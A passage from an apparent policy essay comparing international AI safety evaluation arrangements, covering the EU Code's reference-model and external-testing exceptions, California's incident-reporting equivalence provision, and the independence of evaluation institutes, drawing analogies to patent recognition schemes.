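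Under the Code, developers identifying a model's risks must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the institutes' Network, if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose. This is much like a patent examiner reading a foreign office's file, since the developer has to consider the information but does not have to adopt its conclusions.

One of the two exceptions to external testing applies if a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is a realistic concession to the shortage of testers, but a developer might also get no suitable applicants because it offered unattractive terms.

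The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which gives developers a limited way to rely on earlier work. Three conditions apply to each risk:

- the developer does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk;
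- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer must also know the reference model well. To use another company's model as the reference, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. In practice, most developers will compare a new model with one of their own.

The Code's comparison with a reference model resembles the PPH's requirement that later claims be no broader than those already allowed. However, the comparison can use lightweight benchmarks, which may miss an increase in a rare but dangerous ability. The developer can also choose a reference model that never went through the Code's full assessment, provided it put that model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and knows of no reason to consider the model's risks unacceptable.

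If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. This rule is a useful way to withdraw reliance when new evidence appears, but an unsafe model could do a lot of harm in six months. The developer's separate duty to correct unacceptable risks might require it to act sooner.

How far others can rely on a safety evaluation depends heavily on what access the evaluators had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. It also points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The Code mentions model versions with the fewest safeguards and time to fix faults in the tests, but leaves developers some room to decide what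 each case requires.

The developer also chooses the evaluators, so the Code only partly answers the worry about lenient testers. Accreditation could make it harder for a developer to appoint a laboratory with no real expertise, though an accredited laboratory could still miss a danger. Under international recognition arrangements, one country accepts another's judgement that a laboratory is competent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governments' ability to cooperate on AI, checks whether a country's accreditation body belongs to such an arrangement.

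### California's equivalent standards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it does so, and violates the state law if it doesn't.

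California would therefore be relying on federal rules, but the office does not have to designate any federal standard and must withdraw a designation if the standard no longer qualifies. Although the federal government promises nothing in return, this is closer to mutual recognition than most patent arrangements are, because the state would normally accept compliance with the federal standard without reviewing each case again.

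The provision shows how a government can avoid duplicate rules without negotiating a common text. It only has to judge whether another set of rules is at least as strict as its own. But California may lose information, since the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. State officials could learn of an incident later than under their own law, unless federal officials told them.

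It also covers much less than a safety institute would need, since it applies to incident reports, not evaluations, and does not let a developer substitute compliance with European rules. Judging whether two reporting rules are equivalent mainly means comparing what developers must report and how quickly. For two evaluations, officials would also have to compare the model versions, safeguards and effort behind each result.

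Another part of the law could help foreign institutes more directly. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, though developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive information. An institute in Nairobi could use the report to see who tested a model and decide what to ask them.

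### Keeping the ability to disagree

An institute that cannot run its own tests has little basis for rejecting another's result. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the Network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya first labelled answers and later designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The published records do not show it running a model, though it may have been able to.

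The paper also covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. When evaluators designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models, they were at most partly independent. A provider that could withdraw any of these could also stop a test or prevent evaluators from repeating it on the next model.

This resembles the developing countries' fear that a few patent offices would examine inventions and the rest would merely approve the results. Trager and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their organisation would monitor companies for countries that lack the capacity to do so, and would help those countries build their own. Adan and colleagues would want such countries to have a say in what the organisation tests, how it tests and what it publishes, with access that continues from one model to the next.

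A shared laboratory could meet those conditions if Kenyan staff could choose which results to check and could order a rerun when something looked wrong.
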